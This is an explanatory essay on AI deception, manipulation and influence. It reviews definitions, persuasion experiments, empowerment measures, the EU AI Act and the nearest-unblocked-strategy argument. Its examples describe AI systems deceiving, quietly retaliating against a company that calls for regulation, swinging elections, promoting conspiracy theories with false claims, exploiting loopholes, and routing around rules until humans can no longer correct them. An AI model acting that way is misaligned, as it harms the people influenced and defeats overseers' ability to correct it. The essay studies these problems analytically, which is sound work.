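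This test handles some cases more sensibly than a truth rule. A teacher who tells a child that the Earth is a ball is not strictly accurate, because the Earth is slightly flattened, but the statement leaves the child less surprised by the truth. A truth rule would need an exception for this.

To apply the criterion, an overseer needs to know how likely the system thinks each state of the world is, what it thinks the listener believes, and how it expects the message to change those beliefs. The listener's actual beliefs do not matter. Dalrymple warned that the criterion treats human mental states as beliefs about the world, which is not fully accurate. For example, a message can influence someone by making them anxious or flattered while leaving their beliefs about the world as accurate as before.

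An overseer also can't rely on the system's own account of what it expects. Thormann (2026) argues that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, so a definition should take account of a system's internal mechanisms. Researchers would have to find the relevant expectations inside the system, which may not have any. The post is meant to cover software that chooses words because they work, without considering whether they are true, but the criterion works only for a system that models what people believe. A sales program that predicts only which message will lead to a purchase has no expectations about the buyer's beliefs to compare.

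The overseer must also choose which facts count. Suppose the briefing on the sports centre reduces the councillor's expected surprise about the site and the building by 5 bits, but misleads them about the running costs, which increases their expected surprise about those by 1 bit. Overall, the councillor is 4 bits better informed, so the briefing passes. It fails if the overseer tests the running costs separately, but then somebody has to know in advance that the running costs matter. The prosecutor's investigation passes even if guilt is the only fact that counts, because on average it brings the judge closer to the truth.

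In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception based on behaviour rather than internal probabilities. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it. A system deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes their decision, the claim is false, the person believes it, and the system does not. A person believes a claim if they act as though they had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently had they seen that it was false. The system intends to cause a decision if getting that decision is its reason for choosing its policy. One test is whether another policy would serve its purpose equally well if the decision were guaranteed anyway.

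Their example is a game in which a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, and sees whether the defender holds its position or retreats. A weak defender would rather retreat, but cares more about not being attacked, so its best policy is to hold its position as a strong one would. The attacker knows that nine out of ten defenders are strong, and leaves them all alone. The weak defender has deceived the attacker without saying anything, and would have retreated if the attacker had been certain to stay away either way.

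To apply this definition to a person, an overseer must know what the person would have done had they known the truth. This is easier to test than a probability in someone's mind. For example, a researcher could show other councillors the running costs and see whether they still support the sports centre. But under this definition, someone who would do the same thing either way has no belief on the matter. A system could therefore falsely persuade a councillor that it has an excellent safety record, and this would not count as deception if no decision depended on the record at the time. A year later, the councillor might rely on that record when voting on whether to give the system more power.

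Sahbane and colleagues built a check for deception and used it to train systems in two small games. Whenever training found a better policy, the check tested it in every possible situation and rejected it if it was deceptive. The systems learned the best honest policies. But the games had only a few possible situations and one round of moves, and the other player's policy was fixed. A conversation with a person has far too many possible situations to test.

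Even a perfect ban on deception would leave an AI system with a lot of influence. Suppose false rumours are circulating about both candidates in an election, and the system is working to get one of them elected. It can correct only the rumours that hurt its candidate, and only in conversations with people who might change their vote. Everyone it talks to ends up better informed, but it may still swing the election.

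### Banning messages

Dalrymple suggested banning autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans. AI supervisors of about human ability, working in isolation, would review each action that such a system proposed and reject any that they could meaningfully interpret as a message with real content. This would rule out the conversations in the persuasion experiments, as well as letters, advertisements and news summaries. Weaker AI systems could still talk to people.

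The ban would not stop a system from conveying information through its actions. The weak defender misled the attacker by holding its position, which a supervisor might well regard as a military move. *A (dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes simulations in which a buyer's purchases revealed its preferences to a seller. The buyers, trained only to maximise their rewards, learned to make choices that hid their preferences, and the sellers learned to be suspicious.

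An action can also look ordinary until someone sees the pattern. Suppose a system that runs a port raises one shipping company's fees, citing the cost of dredging, a week after the company calls for tighter regulation of AI. Some months later the company repeats the call, and its ships start waiting longer for a berth. A supervisor who reviews each decision separately may find good reasons for all of them, but the company will understand the connection. To catch this, the supervisor would have to look at the system's decisions over many months and know what the company was doing at the time.

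A shop's layout can steer people without anyone having to interpret it, so a ban on meaningful messages would permit that steering too. The ban would also permit the supplier that makes people depend on it for food, as long as the supplier sent them no messages.

Stricter supervisors would block many useful actions, because people draw conclusions from almost everything a system does. When a system repairs a bridge and removes the barriers, drivers conclude that the bridge is safe. If the system were not allowed to tell people that, even indirectly, it could not reopen the bridge. A system that manages the water supply would have to shut off the water without warning anyone, unless humans or weaker systems sent out the notices.

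In one of the games that Sahbane and colleagues designed, banning a system from communicating leaves people much worse off than letting it lie occasionally. A player has to guess which of three equally likely numbers has come up, and a system that knows the answer can send a signal. An honest system always signals the right number, so a player who follows its signals is always right. A deceptive system profits from signalling a wrong number 10% of the time, so a player who follows its signals is right 90% of the time. If the system has no influence on the player, the player is right only a third of the time.

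People would also lose help with beliefs that are hard to correct. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who held such beliefs. The AI still reduced belief when it wrote half as much, or sent a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect became much smaller only when the AI had to argue without facts or evidence. Human experts could in principle supply the same evidence, but few know enough about every theory a believer might raise. Models of about human ability could still give some of this help under Dalrymple's ban, since most of the conversations used GPT-4 or GPT-5.2.

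These weaker models would need a rule of their own, because the AI that wrote at human length and speed was still as persuasive as a champion debater. A channel could also be narrower than conversation, such as an oracle that may return only a few bits. A commenter replying to Dalrymple thought a complete ban was probably unrealistic, because countries and companies already use such systems as weapons in economic competition.

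### Does it matter whether the influence is hidden?

A designer who thinks the drawbacks of these bans are too great could allow persuasion as long as it is open. This would fit Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. But open persuasion can be much more powerful than hidden influence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no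 question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

A rule against hidden influence would therefore have permitted the open conversation, which worked, and forbidden only the hidden chatbot, which hardly did. The two groups also differed in how much argument they heard, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker. The open conversation was devoted to economic policy, whereas the hidden chatbot had to wait for users to mention it, and people asking about recipes and spreadsheets may seldom do so. An assistant that raised the subject itself could argue more often, though its users might then notice what it was doing.

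The experiment also tested a political opinion, which people may have formed long before. Someone who asks an assistant which kettle to buy probably has no strong view about kettles, and will hear its recommendation just before deciding. A hidden preference for one brand could matter much more in that case.

Disclosure can still help, depending on what people learn from it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that someone can instruct an AI model to persuade, and that it may select information to favour one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in political opinions by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. The warnings did not noticeably reduce people's general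 trust in AI.

Telling people only that AI wrote a message seems to do much less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which most participants believed such labels, but the messages were just as persuasive with them as without. Someone who reads "written by AI" learns nothing about what the message is for. A useful disclosure rule would have to require telling readers that the system is trying to persuade them, and perhaps who instructed it to.

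Even telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them may have little effect when its argument rests on facts. In one version of the debunking experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and it reduced their beliefs about as much as it did without the warning. The group was large enough that the researchers would probably have noticed a halving of the effect, but they could have missed a smaller loss. This is welcome for debunking, since people should respond to good evidence whoever presents it. But a warning may also do little against misleading evidence when people can't see what the AI has left out.

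Some writers doubt that AI persuasion matters much outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that participants in an experiment, unlike voters, have agreed to pay attention. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. He also argues that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising but did worse than the polls predicted. That is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many other reasons.

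The low reply rate is a good reason not to assume that a campaign could move millions of voters by 20 points. It is less reassuring about assistants, whose users already come to them for advice. Tadepalli also sets aside AI systems that control what a platform recommends. These systems don't need to start a conversation, and users may never see their recommendations as arguments.

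## Does a rule protecting autonomy close the gap?

A ban on every message would still let a system arrange a shop's shelves, delay a company's ships or make a town depend on it for food. An autonomy rule could cover all of these because it protects a person's ability to decide, whatever channel the influence uses. It applies the same test to a locked door, a slanted briefing and an exclusive contract.

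Critch's remarks on corrigibility include a rule that a system must not reduce an operator's autonomy, even through the dashboard the operator is watching. But the remarks don't include a way to measure autonomy, and a machine can't follow the rule until somebody supplies a measure or a judge.

### Counting a person's options

One measure that a machine can at least estimate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is high when a person's actions make a large difference to what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, write it as

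$$E^H(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here $s$ is the person's present situation, $A_{0:H-1}$ is their next $H$ actions, and $S_H$ is the situation after them. The formula gives the number of bits that the actions carry about $S_H$.

Suppose a woman at a crossroads is equally likely to take any of four streets. Her choice determines where she ends up, so it carries 2 bits. If someone blocks two of the streets, and trying either one leaves her where she started, she has a 25% chance of ending up in each open street and a 50% chance of staying at the crossroads, so her choice carries 1.5 bits. If a driverless taxi takes her to the station whatever she tells it, her choice carries 0 bits.

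A system can use this measure without knowing which street she wants. The measure also gives a clear answer in the case of the person sealed into their house in concrete, where infiltration depended on how one described the action. The person can no longer reach the next street, whatever they do, so their empowerment has fallen.

Persuasion is harder to detect. For example, the buyer might buy whenever a message says "scarce", while the seller chooses the message by tossing a coin. Klyubin's original measure of empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing could give. The buyer can buy or walk away, with different results, so the value is 1 bit both before and after the message. Yang and colleagues' "effective empowerment" depends on how the person actually chooses. Measured before the toss, it is also 1 bit, because the buyer buys half the time and their action determines the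 result. The buyer therefore has as much empowerment as a yes-or-no choice allows, even though the seller controls every purchase.

Effective empowerment falls to zero if the seller sends "scarce" every time, because an action that never varies carries no information. But it also falls to zero when an honest nurse convinces every patient to accept a vaccine, or when someone always makes the same choice because they know what they want. A system built to maximize this measure would therefore score higher if its user stayed undecided.

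Measured this way, empowerment is also higher in the automated economy, at least while the machines work. A household that picks evenly among 1,000 products from an automated supplier has about 10 bits of empowerment in that choice, while a household that can grow four crops has 2 bits. The first household's empowerment falls only when the supplier stops or changes its terms, perhaps decades later. Dependence would count as a loss only if the calculation extended that far and included a realistic probability of the shutdown.

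### Helping one person at another's expense

A system that protects one person's options can reduce somebody else's. Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 25 squares containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander are simple programs that move towards their goals, with boxes in the way, and get a new goal each time they reach one. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither training objective took the bystander into account.

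An assistant disempowers the bystander, in their definition, if the bystander's total empowerment over the run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random. They tried four sets of abilities, with 100 random layouts for each:

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment when it maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment when it serves the user's goal |
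|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the goal-serving assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-based assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander because their calculation already assumed it would wander.

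Because the figures compare the trained assistant with a random one, the trained assistant can count as disempowering a bystander it never touched. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant may move the box by accident, but the trained assistant leaves it there because moving it never helps the user. Dalrymple's test, which lets a system withhold a cure from a dying person, would not count leaving the box there as a violation.

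Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. They weighted both people equally and note that nobody knows the right weights, which matters more when a system serves one company in a city of a million people.

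Nobody in the grid has opinions to change, so the experiment tests only obstruction. In real life, an assistant could leave a person with every option they had before and still change which one they want.

### When may a system change what people want?

People change what they want all the time, often because of the people around them. Critch calls this "preference plasticity" and doesn't want to ban it, although he knows of no principle for when it should happen. He asks what such a principle could be based on, other than our own preferences about it. A system that had already changed those preferences could then lead us to choose a principle that suited it.

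Nora Ammann, who now runs the Safeguarded AI programme, addressed the problem in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*. The post *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that human values are malleable. The series' central requirement is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that froze everyone's values as they are today would therefore also violate this requirement.

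Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it came about, so nobody has to decide whether the new values are better. She looks at how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies video after video, and a few weeks later is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate, while Finley's has something of both.

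One commenter objected that some good changes can't be interrupted safely, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her criterion would sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. But she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

A system that works slowly could satisfy much of this criterion and still do harm. Finley can close the app at any time, but after three weeks of videos no longer wants to. An assistant could remind its user every day that they are free to leave, and influence only how much they want to stay. Ammann calls her account a starting point and proposes to test it on cases from parenting and education, where adults deliberately shape what children will later want.

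### Which self should judge?

An alternative is to ask the person whether they approve of the change, but their answer may depend on when they are asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100. If the system shows him them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and from then on scores the same action at +100.

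Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and Bob scores each step according to his views at the time. Showing him the theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, because by then he has been converted and approves. The total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for whose judgement should count, and find a fault in each:

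| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | The system may hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The selves they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
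| The person at each moment, if the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every self they could become, each with a veto | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Some of these standards resemble methods already in use. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to rate answers after reading them, which is close to letting the final self judge. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. The fourth standard is close to training methods that don't count what a system gains by influencing people.

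Letting the starting self judge can cause influence as well as prevent it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

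The last standard in the table gives the most protection. It lets the system influence someone only if every self they could become would be at least as well off as with no system. In Bob's case, his original self vetoes the conspiracy theories. But a self with bad judgement also has a veto. Suppose a man endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If that self would rate any challenge to those ways of thinking as worse than doing nothing, the chatbot can't challenge them.

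Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers can describe a change that seems harmless or even good. If the example involved piano lessons that a boy hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would side with the later self. A rule that uses only the scores and the order of events can't distinguish the boy from Bob. The model leaves out how the change came about, which Ammann's criterion depends on, and it can't directly represent a person's wishes about how their own preferences may change. Adding such wishes would help, though Bob's wishes about being influenced might change along with the rest of his views.

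Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. This seems reasonable when the helper is a friend or a teacher, but someone would still have to judge whether an AI system's behaviour was acceptable.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union already has a legal rule of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) list protecting individual autonomy among the ban's purposes and set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

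The first condition is that somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This includes general-purpose chatbots, whose makers must take reasonable steps before release to prevent harmful manipulation.

The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The Act defines none of these terms. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines someone's autonomy by design or in its objective aim. No human has to intend this, so the ban can cover a system that learned in training that manipulation works. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

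*Recital 29* of the Act's preamble adds that AI can deceive people by nudging them into decisions in a way that impairs their free choice. A default or a page layout could therefore count, as well as a message.

The third condition is that the technique aims at, or results in, a material distortion of behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The Commission draws here on consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but may consider a particular individual when the influence is personal.

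Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and may fall on someone other than the person whose behaviour was distorted.

Pension software that puts only the employees who never read forms into the fund with the highest fees could well break this rule. An employee who saves €3,000 a year for 40 years and earns 4% after fees instead of 5% ends up about €77,000 poorer. The third condition is less certain, because the employer could argue that the software did not impair an informed decision, since these employees would not have read the form anyway.

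Much of the influence in the earlier examples would remain legal under this article. If a shopping assistant misleads ten million people into overpaying by €3 each, the total is €30 million, but the Commission requires the effect on each individual to be significant. Consumer law has no such threshold and might apply instead. The owner of the inferior file format uses none of the listed techniques, since the promise is open and genuine. Neither does a supplier that makes people dependent by selling them cheap food. A system that helps its candidate by correcting only the rumours that hurt that candidate would probably not cause the required kind of harm.

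The Commission also permits some hidden influence for a person's own good. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Philosophers who think manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them would object. The article protects autonomy only where losing it leads to some other serious harm.

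The rule also does not restrict lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they hear. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, but a system that secretly reads a shopper's emotions and offers a higher price when they are most likely to accept it counts as manipulation.

### Who enforces the ban?

National authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

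The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement of the Act's bans as highly fragmented. Ireland's draft law, for example, divides responsibility for them among its central bank, workplace commission, media regulator and data protection authority. An assistant that gave someone slanted advice about a loan, a job and a news story could fall under several of these authorities at once. The bans became enforceable in August 2025, but by early 2026 no authority had announced any action under them.

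Denmark's digital agency has since reported completing its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, September 2026). A telemarketing company could break several of the bans, including the one on reading employees' emotions, so the inspections are weak evidence about manipulation. The following month, Euronews reported a first enforcement test for the EU's AI rules, but the test concerned incidents at AI laboratories (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

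The European Commission has its own powers over the companies that build AI models. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and that it lists harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" that the rules cover. An official who can interview a company's staff may learn things about a system that its users could not, which could help with influence that looks harmless in any single conversation.

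### Rules that developers write

AI companies also have their own rules on influence. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.

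These rules are stricter than Article 5 in that they apply to small harms as well as large ones. A one-sided briefing about the sports centre could break either company's rule even if it cost nobody much money. But the model has to apply the rule first, during the conversation, and a model with a reason to persuade someone is unreliable at assessing its own persuasion. Anthropic's warning sign is also better suited to hidden influence than to open persuasion, which moved political opinions much further in the eight-week chatbot experiment.

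The experiments on conspiracy theories give some idea of how models behave under pressure, although they weren't designed to test these documents. When the models were allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, but Claude Opus 4.6 promoted them effectively, often with false claims. This suggests that a company's rule may not hold when whoever sets up the system asks for the opposite.

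### Could a powerful AI be the judge?

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes giving an artificial superintelligence (ASI) the job of keeping the peace between countries. He imagines that the leading powers would build it jointly and give it narrow duties. The term "night-watchman" comes from the minimal state that Nozick popularised, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. After writing the post, Neyman learned that Dalrymple and the researcher Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

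The watchman would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman assumes that people already know how to build a system that reliably keeps to its duties.

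He also wants the watchman to prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics". In his example, the United States tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will produce drawings of Muhammad. American law allows such drawings, so the watchman would have to recognise that the United States was using them as a threat. One commenter replied that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does.

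Another commenter worried that a superintelligence under American or Chinese control might use propaganda to disrupt the other country's culture, without any soldier crossing a border. The watchman could prevent this, but the commenter thought that legitimate and illegitimate influence would be harder to tell apart than the other things on Neyman's list, and that a slightly wrong definition might lock in a bad result.

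If tanks cross from Russia into Poland, satellites can show where they are, and both governments know where the border runs. Suppose instead that a Chinese company's assistant becomes popular in the United States, and its users gradually become more sympathetic to China's position on Taiwan. The assistant may be manipulating them, or they may have heard good arguments for the first time. Even if the watchman read every conversation, it would still have to decide which arguments people ought to find convincing. It would also have to judge the American assistants that argue for the opposite position.

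Invasions have hard cases too. A commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, and Neyman accepts that the founding powers might have to agree on an exception for Taiwan. For ambiguities the powers don't foresee, he suggests a court-like panel, or instructing the watchman to simulate a panel and do whatever its members would agree on. A panel may work well for a disputed border, but on propaganda its members would have opinions that earlier propaganda had helped to form, and whoever chose them would strongly influence the result.

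The watchman would have enormous influence, since every government would plan around what it might forbid. Even if it never abused its position, this would be close to what republican political theory calls domination. Neyman would let the major powers change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus. If its definition of illegitimate influence wrongly allowed one country's propaganda, the definition would stand until that country agreed to change it.

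## Does each added rule only move the problem to the next permitted strategy?

A rule about information doesn't restrict offers or changes to a person's surroundings, and a rule about autonomy permits any influence that its definition of autonomy misses. A designer who finds such a gap can add a rule to close it. How long the designer has to keep adding rules depends on what the system does when a rule blocks its best option.

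Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment, gives the general argument. Suppose a system scores its possible actions by how well they serve its goal, and the highest-scoring one, $X$, is harmful. Its programmers lower the scores of $X$ and every similar action they can describe. If they miss a close variant, $X'$, the system will probably choose it, because whatever made $X$ score well usually makes its close variants score well too.

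### The heroin story

Arbital's example is a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that heroin would make people happy and plans to give them some. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin. The system then plans to use cocaine, and after the programmers penalise every drug on the official list, it plans to invent a new one.

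The programmers penalise all forced drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and then to pay humans instead. When they ban that, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They ban this too, and it goes back to the landladies' rubbish. The programmers think they have solved the problem. But the system keeps getting more capable until they can no longer change it against its will, and then it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

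A single membrane constraint could have blocked the heroin, the cocaine, the new drug and the ending of this story, because forced drugging and altering brains both bypass the senses. That is an advantage over banning drugs by name. However, paying people and advertising both use permitted channels. A rule that covered crossings the system causes through other people would still forbid it from paying one person to inject another. But if it paid or persuaded people to inject themselves, they would be opening their own membranes.

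According to Arbital, we should expect each added rule to move the problem to the next permitted strategy when the system searches for actions that lead to some result, there are too many possible actions to describe all those close to the forbidden one, and nobody has told the system exactly what is valuable.

### Getting Ada to sell

Suppose a property company uses an AI system to buy up a street, and Ada doesn't want to sell her house. The system has six options, which it scores by how well they serve its goal of getting the house. The scores here are invented. The designer adds one rule at a time:

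| Rule just added | Best option left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forge Ada's signature | 10 |
| Membrane constraint | Lie to her | 9 |
| Ban on falsehood | Tell her selected truths | 8 |
| Ban on misleading messages | Let the neighbouring plots decay | 7.5 |
| Ban on spoiling her surroundings | Make an offer that expires tonight | 7 |
| Ban on artificial deadlines | Make an honest offer | 3 |

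The membrane constraint blocks the forgery only if a signature, and not just the movement of her hand, counts as one of Ada's actions. Otherwise the designer needs a separate rule against forgery.

The first four rules together reduce the system's score by only 3 points out of 10. A designer who checked whether the lying had stopped would conclude that the ban on falsehood had worked perfectly, even though the system had lost only one point and was still misleading Ada. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Letting the neighbouring plots decay hurts everyone on the street, so the ban on misleading messages might protect Ada's beliefs but leave her neighbours worse off than before.

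The word "nearest" is slightly misleading here, because the system picks the highest-scoring action still permitted, not the one most similar to what was forbidden. Similar actions often have similar scores, as lies and selected truths do. Neglecting a plot of land is nothing like telling a lie, but the system turns to it soon afterwards because it works nearly as well.

With six options, five rules are enough, and Ada gets an honest offer that she can refuse. But suppose the system gets better at planning and thinks of two more options. It could find Ada's daughter an excellent job in another city, which scores 6.8 because Ada would probably want to follow her. Or it could buy out Ada's friends at generous prices until she no longer knows anybody on the street, which scores 6.5. Neither involves a falsehood, a misleading message, a neglected plot or a deadline. The system's best score rises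 from 3 to 6.8, almost what it was before the last rule.

These options are also harder to ban. People find jobs for each other's children and buy each other's houses all the time, usually with good results. A rule against the system doing either would have to refer to the system's reasons, or it would also forbid many actions that help people.

A rough calculation shows why the number of options matters. Suppose the rules have a 99% chance of covering each harmful option that scores higher than an honest offer, independently of the others. The chance that they cover every such option is 95% if there are five, but about 1 in 23,000 if there are 1,000. If they miss even one, the system can still use it. This calculation is too pessimistic if the rules are general, because a single good rule can cover hundreds of options.

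### Where the argument can fail

To conclude that more rules would only move manipulation around, one has to accept several claims, and each of them is open to doubt.

One is that the system picks its actions for their results. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under the entry that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises some goal minus a few improvised penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". He accepts the argument but takes it as a reason to build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal, and he expects most reasonable researchers to work on such designs anyway.

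The entry's author replied that advanced systems will probably maximise something over a rich set of options. The author expected this even of "approval agents", which are meant to do whatever their overseer would approve of, once somebody worked out the details. Christiano's advice is sensible for researchers who are free to choose their design. It helps Ada less, because the property company wants houses and will pay for a system that gets them.

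Some evidence suggests that training models for results makes them exploit loopholes more often. On one benchmark of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports this comparison but calls it suggestive because it covers only one family of models.

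Another claim, that some harmful option will always escape a rule's wording, is false in noughts and crosses. If a program may not play in the centre, nobody has to worry about an equivalent square with a different name, because there are only nine squares to check. The real world is much harder to check. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated shape.

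The rules could still be complete in a complicated world, because one short rule can cover infinitely many actions. For example, "send Ada nothing" forbids every possible letter to her. But rules this easy to state usually forbid good actions along with bad ones.

For membranes, Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis conflicts with the view, from a reply to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, that no finite set of duties would ensure humanity's survival. Nobody has proved either view. But Dalrymple's hypothesis requires only enough prohibitions to make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. This is a much lower standard than preventing manipulation, so the hypothesis could be true even if manipulation still happened and Ada lost her house.

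The argument also assumes that nobody can tell the system exactly what counts as a good result. Chess has too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmers don't have to correct its judgement move by move. Arbital imagines an early program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board because it plays badly. If its programmers forbid that, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge.

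For Ada, the equivalent of checkmate would be an exact account of when influence on her is legitimate, but philosophical accounts disagree even about simple cases. A modern language model may not need an exact account, since it can often recognise manipulation from an ordinary description, as a person can. That is a good reason for more hope than Arbital offers. But a property company's model could recognise manipulation and still get better results by using it.

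The argument also assumes that whatever the system does next will be nearly as harmful. Arbital's evidence comes from human law, where a business that loses a profitable practice often adopts another that barely complies. But the second-best scheme often makes less money, and regulators count that as progress. Similarly, instructing GPT-4o to argue accurately greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories without ending it. Whether the next option is nearly as harmful has to be measured case by case.

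Finally, the heroin story ends badly only because the programmers lose the ability to correct the system. Arbital accepts that things might go well if the system always checked new kinds of plan with its users, never deceived them and let them change its goal. Adding rules would then be tedious but not disastrous. These safeguards are harder to rely on when the system can influence people, because it can persuade the users who check its plans.

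### Learning what the rules have in common

In 2017, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to avoid writing endless rules. His example in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They add a rule against breaking blue vases, then one for red vases, and so on. It would be better if the robot took the first few rules as examples and worked out that it shouldn't break any vases.

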